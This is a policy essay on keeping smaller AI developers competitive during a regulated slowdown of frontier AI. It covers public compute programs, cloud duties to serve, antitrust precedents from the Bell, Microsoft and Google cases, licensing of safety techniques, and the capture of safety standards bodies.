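The US program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and students time on government supercomputers and access to machines and models that companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the program and counts more than 800 projects so far. The pilot's computing power is equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. Recent funding has gone mainly to organization. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center in San Diego (Bruch 2026), and the terms in Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* rule out spending it on infrastructure. In August, NSF also announced a $100 million program for state and regional hubs, which should add some capacity.

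California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, has been written into law but not built. SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. The report must estimate the cost of building and maintaining the cluster. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* makes all this conditional on funding, which the legislature had apparently not provided.

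Europe has gone further. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories". These combine a supercomputer with training and advice, and give startups and small companies free computing time for innovation projects. The largest machine among them, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The European Commission also plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 newer chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help private consortia build them.

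Public compute has helped a commercial challenger in Europe. When the French startup Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy. It also thanked CoreWeave, a private cloud provider, so public compute was only part of its supply.

Britain has published the most about results. The £250 million first stage of its AI Research Resource paid for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation by the consultants London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to innovations, products or services. These are users' own judgments, and users have an incentive to praise a machine they can use for free. A companion study estimates that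 Britain's public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1.

Capacity was sufficient during the period the consultants studied, but they saw signs of strain as Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, began giving compute to the startups it invests in. That fund is the part of the British program closest to what C needs. Like the cloud providers, though, it both invests in startups and supplies their compute, so officials could favor some companies over others.

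National programs meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute, according to a separate study by Technopolis. The true figure may be lower, because the study's survey probably reached too many people who already use national facilities. Technopolis expects demand to grow about thirtyfold by 2031. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, so national programs could meet a smaller share of demand even if it keeps that promise.

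### What public machines could train

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million. The table compares public machines with Colossus 2. The last column shows how long each would take to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply, if it did nothing else and its chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

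| Machine | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot | 5,000 | 0.4% | 579 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.5% | 536 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 2% | 121 |
| British resource at twenty times Isambard-AI | 110,000 | 9% | 26 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 230,000 | 20% | 13 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,160,000 | 100% | 2.5 |

The gigafactory figure assumes that each chip is worth 2.3 H100s, as Google's current TPU is. The figures for the public programs all overstate the computing power available to each project, because hundreds of projects share each machine.

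Public compute is therefore too small for frontier work, as critics usually say. C, with 87,000 H100s, already has about sixteen times as much compute as Isambard-AI. The gap in budgets is at least as wide. Mantell and Stewart report that the largest cloud and internet companies are on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 2 at $58 billion when finished.

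But some challengers don't need to repeat A's training run. C's distilled 90-point model took only 8 × 10^24 operations, which the whole US pilot could perform in 46 days. Small public machines can support distillation, specialized models and research on better training methods, but they can't serve a company's millions of customers, and their rules often forbid it.

A gigafactory, by contrast, could repeat A's run of 10^27 operations in about four months. Public compute on that scale could create a new frontier developer, possibly one that an American slowdown doesn't cover.

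### Paying the same suppliers

In *Democratize AI?* (2021), the AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society argued that the planned US resource would deepen dependence on the large technology companies if it rented their infrastructure. The pilot's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). At the launch, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia contributed $30 million in technology and support. A researcher who learns to work on Microsoft's cloud with free credits is likely to stay there after the credits run out.

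The effect on competition depends on what the government buys. The public supercomputers Isambard-AI and JUPITER run on Nvidia chips, so the money goes to a company that already dominates its market, but Nvidia doesn't lead in frontier models and the state decides who uses the machine. When a government buys cloud credits, the provider keeps the machine and the customer relationship, and it often owns a stake in one of the leading developers. Public ownership therefore costs more at the start but does more for competition. A government that has to rent can still limit the harm to competition by buying from several providers and letting users spend their credits with any of them. It could also buy from smaller cloud companies that have no frontier developer of their own.

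### Duties to serve

Public computers take years to build, but a law could open existing private ones much sooner. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for such a law in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They treat chips and cloud computing like railroads or telephone networks, which many other businesses depend on, and would apply the rules American law developed for such industries, including a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. They also propose publicly owned alternatives, so the two tools in this section can be used together.

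A rule requiring cloud providers to offer all developers equal terms would stop a provider from refusing a smaller developer because it competes with the provider's partner. The rule would help less with price. The provider could still offer its best rate to anyone who signs for three years, and a smaller developer can't do that if its investors haven't promised money for that long. A long contract protects the provider against idle machines, so the discount isn't simply favoritism.

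A government could sign the long contract itself and sublet the capacity in short blocks. If it paid $44 for computing that costs $100 at pay-as-you-go prices, and kept the machines 80% busy, it would break even by charging startups $55 for the same amount. Taxpayers would bear the risk that too few startups rent the capacity.

Regulators could also require providers to set capacity aside. If a cloud with 200 units had to offer 5% of them to developers outside the leading group, C could triple its compute. Regulators would need to watch the details, because a reluctant provider could fill the quota with its oldest chips or put C at the back of every queue. Limits on exclusive contracts would also help, by leaving smaller clouds free to compete for big customers and grow, as would making it easier to switch providers. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging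 customers for switching, which removes one of the barriers that CSET describes, though not the cost of rewriting software.

Chipmakers have so far had no such duties. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate attached to its defense bill in 2025, would have required them to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and some other countries. Congress dropped the provision that December. Even if it had passed, a leading developer could have bought all the chips on offer, because the act gave small American buyers no priority over large ones.

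American telephone regulation shows that a duty to serve can bring in competitors quickly, but that they may not outlast it. A 1996 law made the regional telephone companies lease parts of their networks to newcomers at regulated prices. By the FCC's count, newcomers' share of local lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to more than 18% at the end of 2004. But many of them leased the entire connection and owned almost nothing. After a federal appeals court struck down key leasing rules in 2004, AT&T and MCI, the best known of the newcomers, retreated from the household market, and within a year two of the regional companies had agreed to buy them. If an access rule expired on the day a slowdown ended, C might not survive as a competitor either.

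Providers would object that they will build less if they have to reserve capacity for smaller developers. That is a fair worry if the quota is large and the price is low, but a small quota at the price A pays would cost them little. Safety is a harder problem, because cloud providers need to be able to refuse a customer who is building something dangerous, and a provider with a stake in A could use the same power to shut out C. A regulator should decide on these refusals, or at least review them within days.

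It is doubtful that any of this could pass in Washington. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called it uncertain how significant the FTC's findings would be under the Trump administration. FTC chairman Ferguson's concern about chips, power and construction is more encouraging, since these duties would apply in those areas.

### When access undoes the slowdown

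Suppose a public program lends C another 20 units, about one and a half gigafactories, and C uses all 25 units for research. Under the rough formula from the comparison of research limits, C's progress rises from 4 points a month to about 8.3, so it reaches 100 points in month 6 instead of month 12.

Suppose that a slowdown halves A's pace and exempts C. After a year A has 124 points, as the lawmakers intended, but C has 151. That is more than the 148 A would have had without the slowdown or the loan, so the access program has more than canceled the slowdown. The formula exaggerates this, since C will have less to copy as it nears the front. But even if C dropped back to 4 points a month on reaching 100, it would finish the year at 125, just ahead of A, and the frontier would be moving at its old speed again.

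Some conflict is unavoidable, because anything that helps C catch up also means another company can build a dangerous model sooner. People who think that having more frontier developers is itself dangerous will oppose access on any terms. For everyone else, the question is whether conditions on access can let C catch up without helping it push the frontier forward.

### Help up to the coverage threshold

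A government could lend compute only to developers below the slowdown's coverage threshold. In the earlier example, that threshold is a moving line 10 points behind the best model, and developers who reach it are limited to 2 points a month. With the extra 20 units, C reaches the line after six months, when it has 102 points and A has 112. Both then advance at 2 points a month. C's gap with A has shrunk from 48 points to 10, which would have taken 19 months without the loan, and the frontier has moved no faster than planned.

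This reconciles the two aims best, but it depends on how the rule works at the line. When C reaches the line, it should come under the same limit as A but keep its machines. If it lost them, it would have a strong reason to stay just below the line, and it would be weakest just as it began to compete directly with A. The limit must also apply to everything C does. Otherwise C could run its permitted work on the public machine and use its own 5 units to go past the line.

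Training runs can also overshoot. A developer at 85 points might start a large run expecting 95 and get 110. Public machines have an advantage here because the operator can see a job's size and require tests at intervals before letting it continue. A private cloud provider could do the same, but C would have good reason to object if that provider held shares in A.

### Access for safety research only

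Lending compute only for safety research carries much less risk of speeding up the frontier, particularly if borrowers must publish their results. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet its minimum safety share partly by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. If A gave away its whole 25% safety share, the nonprofits would have 25 units, five times what C owns. That could produce a lot of independent research. Better independent testers would also make it harder for A to define safety in its own favor.

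A safety-only program would do little to prevent entrenchment, because universities and nonprofits aren't trying to sell models. C would benefit a little if the law required it to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, because it could do that work on the public machine and free 1.25 of its own units. But that would also weaken the slowdown slightly, since C could use the freed units for capability research. A safety-only program is worth having for its own sake, but lawmakers shouldn't present it as help for challengers.

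### Moving capacity that the slowdown leaves idle

A rule that limits A to 5 units of capability research frees 59 of the 64 it was using, and whatever A can't use for customers may sit idle. Leasing the idle chips to challengers looks attractive because chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive, and because leasing requires no new construction.

A voluntary market probably wouldn't get A's spare machines to C. A company with spare machines will prefer the tenants who can pay the most. SpaceX has started renting out part of its capacity, and its customers include Anthropic and Google. If A could choose its tenant, it might also ask for shares or a license in return, as the cloud providers did, which would make C dependent on A. A law would have to give priority to developers below the threshold, set the price near cost and keep A from inspecting what its tenants run. Where A rents its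 machines, the law would also have to release A from that part of its contract, or A would go on paying for compute that its challengers use.

The danger to the slowdown depends on how the challengers use the chips. If C trains on 20 of A's idle units, the effect is the same as with the public loan, and C needs the same limit at the threshold. If B uses the units to serve customers, no research speeds up, and B would gain in the competition for customers, where this kind of slowdown threatens it most. Leases for serving customers could therefore be open to challengers at any level of capability, and leases for training only to those below the threshold.

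These leases should outlast the slowdown, perhaps by a year or two. The company leasing out the machines will want them all back on the day the limits end, but a smaller developer that has built its business on them will need time to find others.

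## Attaching antitrust remedies to a slowdown

A challenger with enough chips can still fail if the leader buys it, blocks its access to customers or refuses to deal with it. When antitrust courts find an illegal monopoly, they use two kinds of remedy. A structural remedy separates businesses, for example by making a company sell a division. A conduct remedy restricts how the company behaves, for example by requiring it to license its technology, make its products work with competitors' products (interoperability) or give up exclusive contracts. A legislature could write either kind into the law that imposes a slowdown and apply it to the leading developers from the start.

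Waiting for a court to do so would take too long, judging by the three best-known American cases.

| Case | Government sued | Remedy | When competitors could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | January 1949 | January 1956 | At once |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | Gradually; Microsoft was still correcting its documentation in 2009 |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | Late fall 2026 at the earliest |

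If A shut C out at the start of a two-year slowdown, the slowdown would probably end before an antitrust trial began. CSET argued in 2025 that the AI market was already starting to solidify and that waiting would let the incumbents extend their power. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) sees no evidence that AI faces a near-term risk of monopoly. Both were writing about a market without a slowdown. A slowdown could weaken the competition that Abbott relies on, which strengthens the case for acting early, but mainly with conditions that would do little harm if the danger never appears.

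Structural remedies don't meet that test. American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Breaking up A could also make a slowdown less safe. Two companies with 50 units each and a copy of the same 100-point model would start level, and the racing model of Armstrong and his co-authors predicts the least caution when competitors are level. Making a cloud provider sell its shares in A would be simpler, because nobody would have to copy a model. Lawmakers could keep that option in case conduct rules fail.

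### The Bell patents

AT&T's Bell System ran most American telephones. Its local companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T also owned, so other manufacturers had few customers. The Justice Department wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept it but had to license its existing patents, more than 7,800 of them, for free, though it could charge a reasonable royalty for later ones. The settlement also barred AT&T from entering any industry outside telecommunications.

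Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents by comparing citations of those patents with citations of closely matched patents from other companies. A new patent cites the older ones it builds on. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase in follow-on innovation at 17% and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it. The increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications.

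The researchers argue that free patents don't help a company that has nobody to sell to. Outside telecommunications, a startup could sell a product based on Bell's patents to anyone, and AT&T couldn't follow it into the market. A startup that made telephone equipment got the same patents, but its main potential customer still bought from Western Electric. A later study by Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer supports this explanation, finding that telecommunications patenting rose after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984.

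Bell had been licensing the transistor for a fee since 1952, so the settlement made an existing trade in licenses cheaper. CSET gives the settlement too much credit when it repeats the view that it started the American semiconductor industry, and says that it let William Shockley and Gordon Teal turn their work at Bell into new companies. Teal had left for Texas Instruments by 1953, and Shockley had found a backer for his laboratory in 1955. The settlement also kept AT&T out of other industries, and the study can't fully separate the effect of that restriction from the effect of free patents.

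C would benefit most from a license from A in markets where A doesn't sell. To compete with A's chatbot, C would also need access to customers.

### Microsoft's protocols

In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states accused Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The trial judge ordered the company to split in two. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the main finding against Microsoft but overturned the breakup. The two sides then settled on conduct remedies, which another judge approved in November 2002.

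Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for promoting competing software, and it had to offer the 20 largest of them uniform terms for Windows. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange messages with Microsoft's server software, so that competitors' servers could work with Windows as well as its own did. A technical committee of three experts, paid by Microsoft, could read the company's source code and investigate complaints. *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, calls that committee instrumental in carrying out the remedies.

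The protocols were much harder to license than Bell's patents, which were already public documents. Microsoft had to write down how its software behaved, and the first version was so poor that in 2006 the company agreed to rewrite much of it. The decree was due to expire in 2007, but the court extended parts of it to 2009 and then to May 2011, largely because the documentation still wasn't good enough.

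People still disagree about the results. The Justice Department called the decree a success when it ended. Supporters point out that the Firefox browser and Google both grew in those years without Microsoft blocking them. Critics answer that Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers. In *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007), William Page and Seldon Childers doubted that the protocol program, despite its enormous cost, had done much for competition. Smartphones also weakened Microsoft's position, and nobody can say how much the decree contributed.

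AI methods are more like Microsoft's protocols than Bell's patents, because much of the knowledge is in private code and in employees' heads. Documenting it all would take a developer too long to be useful in a two-year slowdown. Lawmakers who want something shared should therefore ask for working software, such as a filter that another company can install, instead of a description.

### Google's search data

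In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, in part by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In his remedies decision of September 2, 2025, he barred Google for six years from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser, voice assistant and Gemini AI app, as MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports. He declined to make Google sell Chrome, and Google may still pay for default placement.

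He also ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" limited information from its index of the web and its records of how people use its search engine. For five years, they can also license Google's search results and text ads to show their own users. Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains that Google doesn't have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained models, and that competitors can't train language models on the licensed results. The data should therefore help a chatbot find current information, but it won't do much to improve the underlying model.

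To qualify, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. C would fail the third of these tests if it had no search product, while OpenAI might well pass. OpenAI is a challenger in search but a leader in AI, so a slowdown law that borrows this scheme should define challengers by their position in the AI market.

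The prohibitions took effect much sooner than the duties to share data. Google has been subject to the ban on exclusive contracts since February 3, 2026, but data sharing had to wait for a technical committee like Microsoft's. The court appointed the first three members in January, and they were negotiating their contracts with Google and the enforcers until the end of March. In May, the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) projected that competitors would receive data in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. In August, the parties were still negotiating over insurance for the committee's staff and which jobs they could take afterwards, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). A slowdown should therefore start with prohibitions, and a government that also wants sharing should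 set up in advance the body that will run it.

The remedies could still change on appeal. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the entire judgment and has asked to suspend data sharing in the meantime. Antitrust enforcers have also appealed, because they consider the remedies too weak. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states as saying that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its past gains. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. The court could therefore rule before competitors have made much use of the data.

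### No acquisitions of challengers

A ban on buying challengers is the easiest condition to justify. In the earlier auction example, A's profit was $8 billion higher without competition from B, while B's profit was $4 billion. Both A and B's owners would therefore gain from a sale at any price between those two figures. Undoing such a purchase later is very hard. The FTC sued in 2020 over Meta's acquisitions of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and lost. It is now trying to revive the case, as Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports.

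A ban on takeovers would also have to cover other deals that remove a challenger just as effectively. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, and paid to license its models without buying the company.

Investors would object that they fund startups partly in the hope of selling them to a large company. Suppose they give C a 20% chance of becoming a $30 billion company and a 50% chance of selling to A for $4 billion, and expect nothing otherwise. C is then worth $8 billion to them. If the ban means the only remaining buyer would pay $2.5 billion, C is worth $7.25 billion, or 9% less. C would find it somewhat harder to raise money, and more so if its investors doubted it could succeed on its own.

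To limit that loss, the ban should apply only to the leaders, so that B and C can still merge. Together they would have 25 units to A's 100. The ban has little effect on safety as long as C is financially healthy. If C is about to fail, though, somebody has to take over a 90-point model that thieves would want to steal. The regulator should be able to approve a sale to any buyer that can protect the model, but to A only if no other buyer can.

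### No new exclusive deals

The ban on exclusive contracts should cover phone makers, publishers that license their text for training, and suppliers of chips or cloud computing. Those suppliers might also have a duty to serve C. The ban can start on the first day because it needs no committee. It wouldn't release customers or suppliers from contracts already signed with A, so lawmakers might also want to let them end those contracts early.

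Banning only exclusive deals does little against a leader with far more money than its rivals. If a phone maker wants $2 billion a year for making a chatbot the default, the price is 5% of A's revenue and twice B's revenue. KGI's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* makes the same argument about search, saying that new entrants, including AI companies, can't match what Google pays for placement. The problem would be worse in a slowdown that left A with money it no longer needed for training. A ban on paying for defaults, which the states want in the Google case, would suit a slowdown better, although phone makers would lose the income and might raise their prices.

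A has one good safety reason to deal with a single supplier, since each additional cloud that stores its model is another place from which someone could steal it. But A can keep its model on one supplier's cloud without stopping that supplier from serving others, so the condition needs no exception for security.

### Equal terms for customers who compete

Many companies build products on a frontier model while competing with its developer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut much of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming tool that competes with Anthropic's own, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic's reluctance to supply OpenAI, its main rival, was understandable, but the cut left Windsurf's customers with less access to Claude. During a slowdown, better models arrive more slowly, so a company cut off from one developer's model would wait longer for a substitute.

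The Microsoft decree, which required uniform terms for large computer makers, is a precedent. For AI, a similar condition could require a developer to offer competitors any model it uses in its own products, at the same price and speed. Otherwise the developer could keep its best model for its own programming tool. The developer could comply by selling the model to competitors or by leaving it out of its own products. If the model is dangerous, leaving it out would be safer.

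A would still need to refuse customers who misuse its model, subject to quick review by a regulator. Distillation is a harder problem, because equal terms could let C get around the slowdown by training on the model's answers. The duty should cover using A's model in products, while the slowdown's own rules should govern whether C may train on those answers.

### Keeping safety information from commercial staff

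A slowdown would require developers to tell a regulator, and sometimes one another, about accidents, security weaknesses and upcoming training runs. A developer's sales staff would benefit from knowing when a rival plans to release its next model. Information barriers, often called firewalls, keep such facts from people who could use them commercially. Abbott also suggests combining or anonymizing data, having an independent administrator hold it, and using clean rooms, where people can study data without taking it away.

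In the Google case, for example, competitors have to give the technical committee confidential plans, and Google has a right to object to the committee's recommendations. Google wanted its outside lawyers and selected in-house lawyers to receive all the third-party material the committee had considered. In a May 2026 order, Judge Mehta limited them to the material the committee relied on, because he feared that companies would otherwise tell the committee less (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

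Business plans get extra protection, and Google can see one only if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to assess a competitor's application. Some states wanted to keep the plans even from Google's outside lawyers, but Mehta thought that went too far. Under the order, if Google asks to show a company's information to more of Google's people and the company doesn't reply, Google may do so. A startup without a lawyer could easily miss such a request, so an AI law should treat silence as a refusal.

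Barriers can also do harm by delaying warnings. If B discovers that a common training method produces models that hide their mistakes, A's engineers need to know within hours. The barrier should let technical warnings through immediately but block release dates, customer names and the scores of unfinished models. At a company as small as C, the same few people may handle both safety and sales, so an outside administrator would have to receive the information for them.

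Karpf's worry that embedded evaluators will apply for jobs at Anthropic also matters here, because they could take secrets with them. A law should set the rules on later employment before anyone is appointed. Six months after the decree took effect, Google and the enforcers had not agreed on how to apply their rules on later employment.

### Licensing safety techniques

Suppose A has spent $200 million on a filter that blocks requests for help in making weapons, and the regulator won't let anyone release a 90-point model without an equally good filter. C would have to raise $200 million to build its own. If the developers instead shared the cost in proportion to revenue, A would pay $195.1 million, B $4.9 million and C nothing until it had sales. C could enter sooner, and its model would be safer than with a cheap filter of its own. A cost-sharing condition is unusual in that it helps both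 competition and safety.

Licensing A's methods for improving models would be much riskier. If the methods halved the compute C needs, C could do as much with its 5 units as it now could with 10. By the rough formula used for the research limits, C would gain about 5.5 points a month instead of 4, so its 90-point model would reach 100 in less than two months instead of two and a half. Thieves would also have more companies to steal the methods from, and a government couldn't take the methods back once they had spread. Such licensing could make sense under a strict cap on compute, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, but under most slowdowns it would spread the danger the slowdown is meant to contain.

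Unfortunately, some techniques belong to both groups. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to respond, began largely as safety research. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The technique made models better at following instructions and much more useful, and it helped make ChatGPT possible.

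A regulator could test a technique by training a small model with and without it. If the technique raises the capability score by more than a point, about a week's progress, the regulator could treat it as a capability technique and exempt it from licensing. The test would miss techniques that only help large models.

If A had to license its safety work, it would have a reason to describe that work as capability work. The minimum safety shares discussed earlier would give it a reason to do the reverse, because safety work counts toward the quota. Combining the two rules would make A describe its work more honestly, because it would have to license anything it counted toward its safety quota, and anything it kept to itself would use up its small allowance for capability research.

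Licensing also has to keep a filter's details from attackers, who could use them to get around it. The four tests for Google's qualified competitors would work fairly well here, with a plan to build AI models replacing the plan to compete in search. But the licensee also needs some protection against being overcharged by A. In Europe, Google must share search data at prices based on its costs. Rijo's *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (2026) reports that the companies buying the data must pass external audits. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, asks who will check the costs Google reports. An auditor should likewise check A's claim that its filter cost $200 million.

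The main drawback of compulsory licensing is that a developer may spend less on safety research if its competitors get the results cheaply. The Bell settlement reduced this problem by letting AT&T charge for later patents. A slowdown also reduces it if the developer must show better safety before advancing, because it then needs the research whether or not others benefit.

### Conditions on companies that broke no law

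AT&T agreed to its conditions to end a lawsuit, and Microsoft and Google had lost at trial. A, by contrast, may be ahead simply because customers prefer its models. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), a summary of its brief, argues that the remedies go too far even for Google. The foundation says that forced sharing has no proper relationship to the violations found at trial, and that the decree reaches generative AI markets that the court never judged. A could make a stronger version of this complaint because it has committed no violation.

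Courts are supposed to limit antitrust remedies to correcting the violation in front of them, but legislatures often require companies that have done nothing wrong to share assets with competitors. The 1996 telephone law, for example, made regional companies lease their networks. Section 308 of the US Clean Air Act is a closer precedent for a slowdown. It lets a court order a company to license a patent for a reasonable royalty if others need the patent to meet certain pollution limits and withholding it would seriously reduce competition. The government has hardly used this power, so it shows only that Congress accepts the principle.

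Europe is now applying the principle to search. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law, puts duties on very large platforms because of their size and position, without any finding of wrongdoing. In July 2026, the European Commission used the law to require Google to share anonymized search data with competing search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The terms include daily records and five years of access, and Google failed to get more than 90% of unique queries removed (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Orders under such a law can still be litigated, and Google has asked an EU court to suspend this one (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*).

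A slowdown also gives lawmakers a reason to impose conditions on the leading developer that ordinary regulation doesn't. If the government stops a challenger from matching the leader's model, it makes the leader's position safer, and the conditions offset that effect of its policy. This holds even if the leader opposed the slowdown. It justifies conditions that preserve challengers' chances for as long as the limits affect them, but it wouldn't justify making the leader give away everything it knows.

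The US government would probably have to pay A for some of what it shared. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The case concerned pesticide test data that the government had used when considering competitors' applications. A company that submitted data knowing the government could use it this way had no claim to compensation, but one that had relied on an earlier promise of secrecy might. A's claim would therefore be strongest for techniques it developed before the law passed, which are the ones C would want first.

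If a court strikes down one part of an American statute, it usually leaves the rest in force. A could then be freed from the conditions but keep the protection. To prevent that, the law could let challengers that pass the safety tests advance to A's level at any pace if a court strikes down the conditions.

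## Deciding who writes and applies the safety standards

Most of the protections for challengers described so far depend on passing a safety test. C may match A's model or license A's filter only after meeting a safety standard. Whoever writes that standard, interprets it or decides when C gets tested can therefore keep C out, even if the rest of the law is fair. Companies in older industries have used safety standards against their rivals in this way, and three of the resulting disputes reached the US Supreme Court.

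### Gas burners, boiler parts and plastic pipe

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested such burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed, but it twice failed to approve Radiant's. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), the company sued the association and ten of its members, which were pipeline companies, gas distributors and burner makers. The complaint alleged that the tests followed no objective standard, that Radiant's competitors influenced them, and that the gas companies refused to supply gas to burners without the seal.

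The lower courts dismissed the case. The appeals court reasoned that the public had lost nothing, since total sales of gas burners had not noticeably fallen. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas was harm enough, regardless of the burner's merits. The Court ruled only on allegations, so the decision doesn't show that the tests were rigged.

Courts have since become more willing to consider justifications for such boycotts, but they are less willing when the group controls something a competitor can't do without. An AI developer needs compute much as Radiant's customers needed gas. If the large cloud providers agreed to host only models with an industry seal, and A helped award the seal, C would have a good claim.

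The second case concerned the interpretation of a standard. Hydrolevel sold a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel before the boiler runs dry and explodes. Its version included a time delay. In 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the subcommittee in charge of the relevant part.

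James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote a reply that in effect called Hydrolevel's product unsafe. The reply went out on ASME stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers about it. When Hydrolevel complained, the matter went back to the same subcommittee, which James by then chaired, and it upheld the main part of the reply. James's role became public only in 1975, through Senate testimony. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold all its assets, apart from the lawsuit, for salvage value.

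In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, although the society had gained nothing from it. In its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court reasoned that the society was best placed to prevent such abuse. Three justices dissented. They pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and they feared that societies would stop answering them. They also said that a judgment as large as the trial court's, which was more than $7 million before an appeals court sent it back for recalculation, would destroy many nonprofits. In 2004 Congress partly addressed these objections by sparing standards bodies triple damages if they register with the government, but the law doesn't protect the companies taking part.

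The third dispute was over plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law, allowed steel conduit. A panel of the association approved a proposal to allow plastic as well, which then needed only a majority vote at the 1980 annual meeting. The steel companies signed up 230 new members to attend and vote no, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted no, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

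The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had broken none of its rules. The jury still awarded the plastics company $3.8 million before trebling, as Judge Lumbard noted in the appeals court. The steel companies argued that they were only lobbying, because governments routinely adopt the code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) because the association was a private body whose members included competitors with a reason to restrain trade. The Court also held that following an association's rules does not excuse a company if those rules fail to prevent bias.

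Frontier developers therefore can't treat a private standards meeting like a meeting with Congress, even if they hope Congress will adopt the result. But all three companies needed years in court. Hydrolevel won its case 11 years after the damaging letter, by which time it no longer had a business. C would need protection that works within weeks.

### How well procedural safeguards work

Standards bodies now have broadly similar safeguards, some of which predate these cases. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), for example, accredits only bodies that follow its rules on balance, openness and appeals.

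Under ANSI's usual test of balance, no single interest group, such as manufacturers, may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. That would stop A and its allies from outvoting everyone else. It works less well if the other seats go to consultants who depend on A for business, and it doesn't help if a later vote is open to anyone who pays a membership fee, as the plastics company found. Either the balanced committee needs to make the final decision, or the final vote needs the same limit on each group's share.

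Publishing reasons has a better record. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing all written questions about its codes with its answers, and according to the foreword, a review had found a few answers that needed technical corrections. Publication also lets a company learn of a damaging interpretation at once, whereas Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer. An AI standards body would have to withhold details that could help attackers, but it could still publish which requirement a model failed and why.

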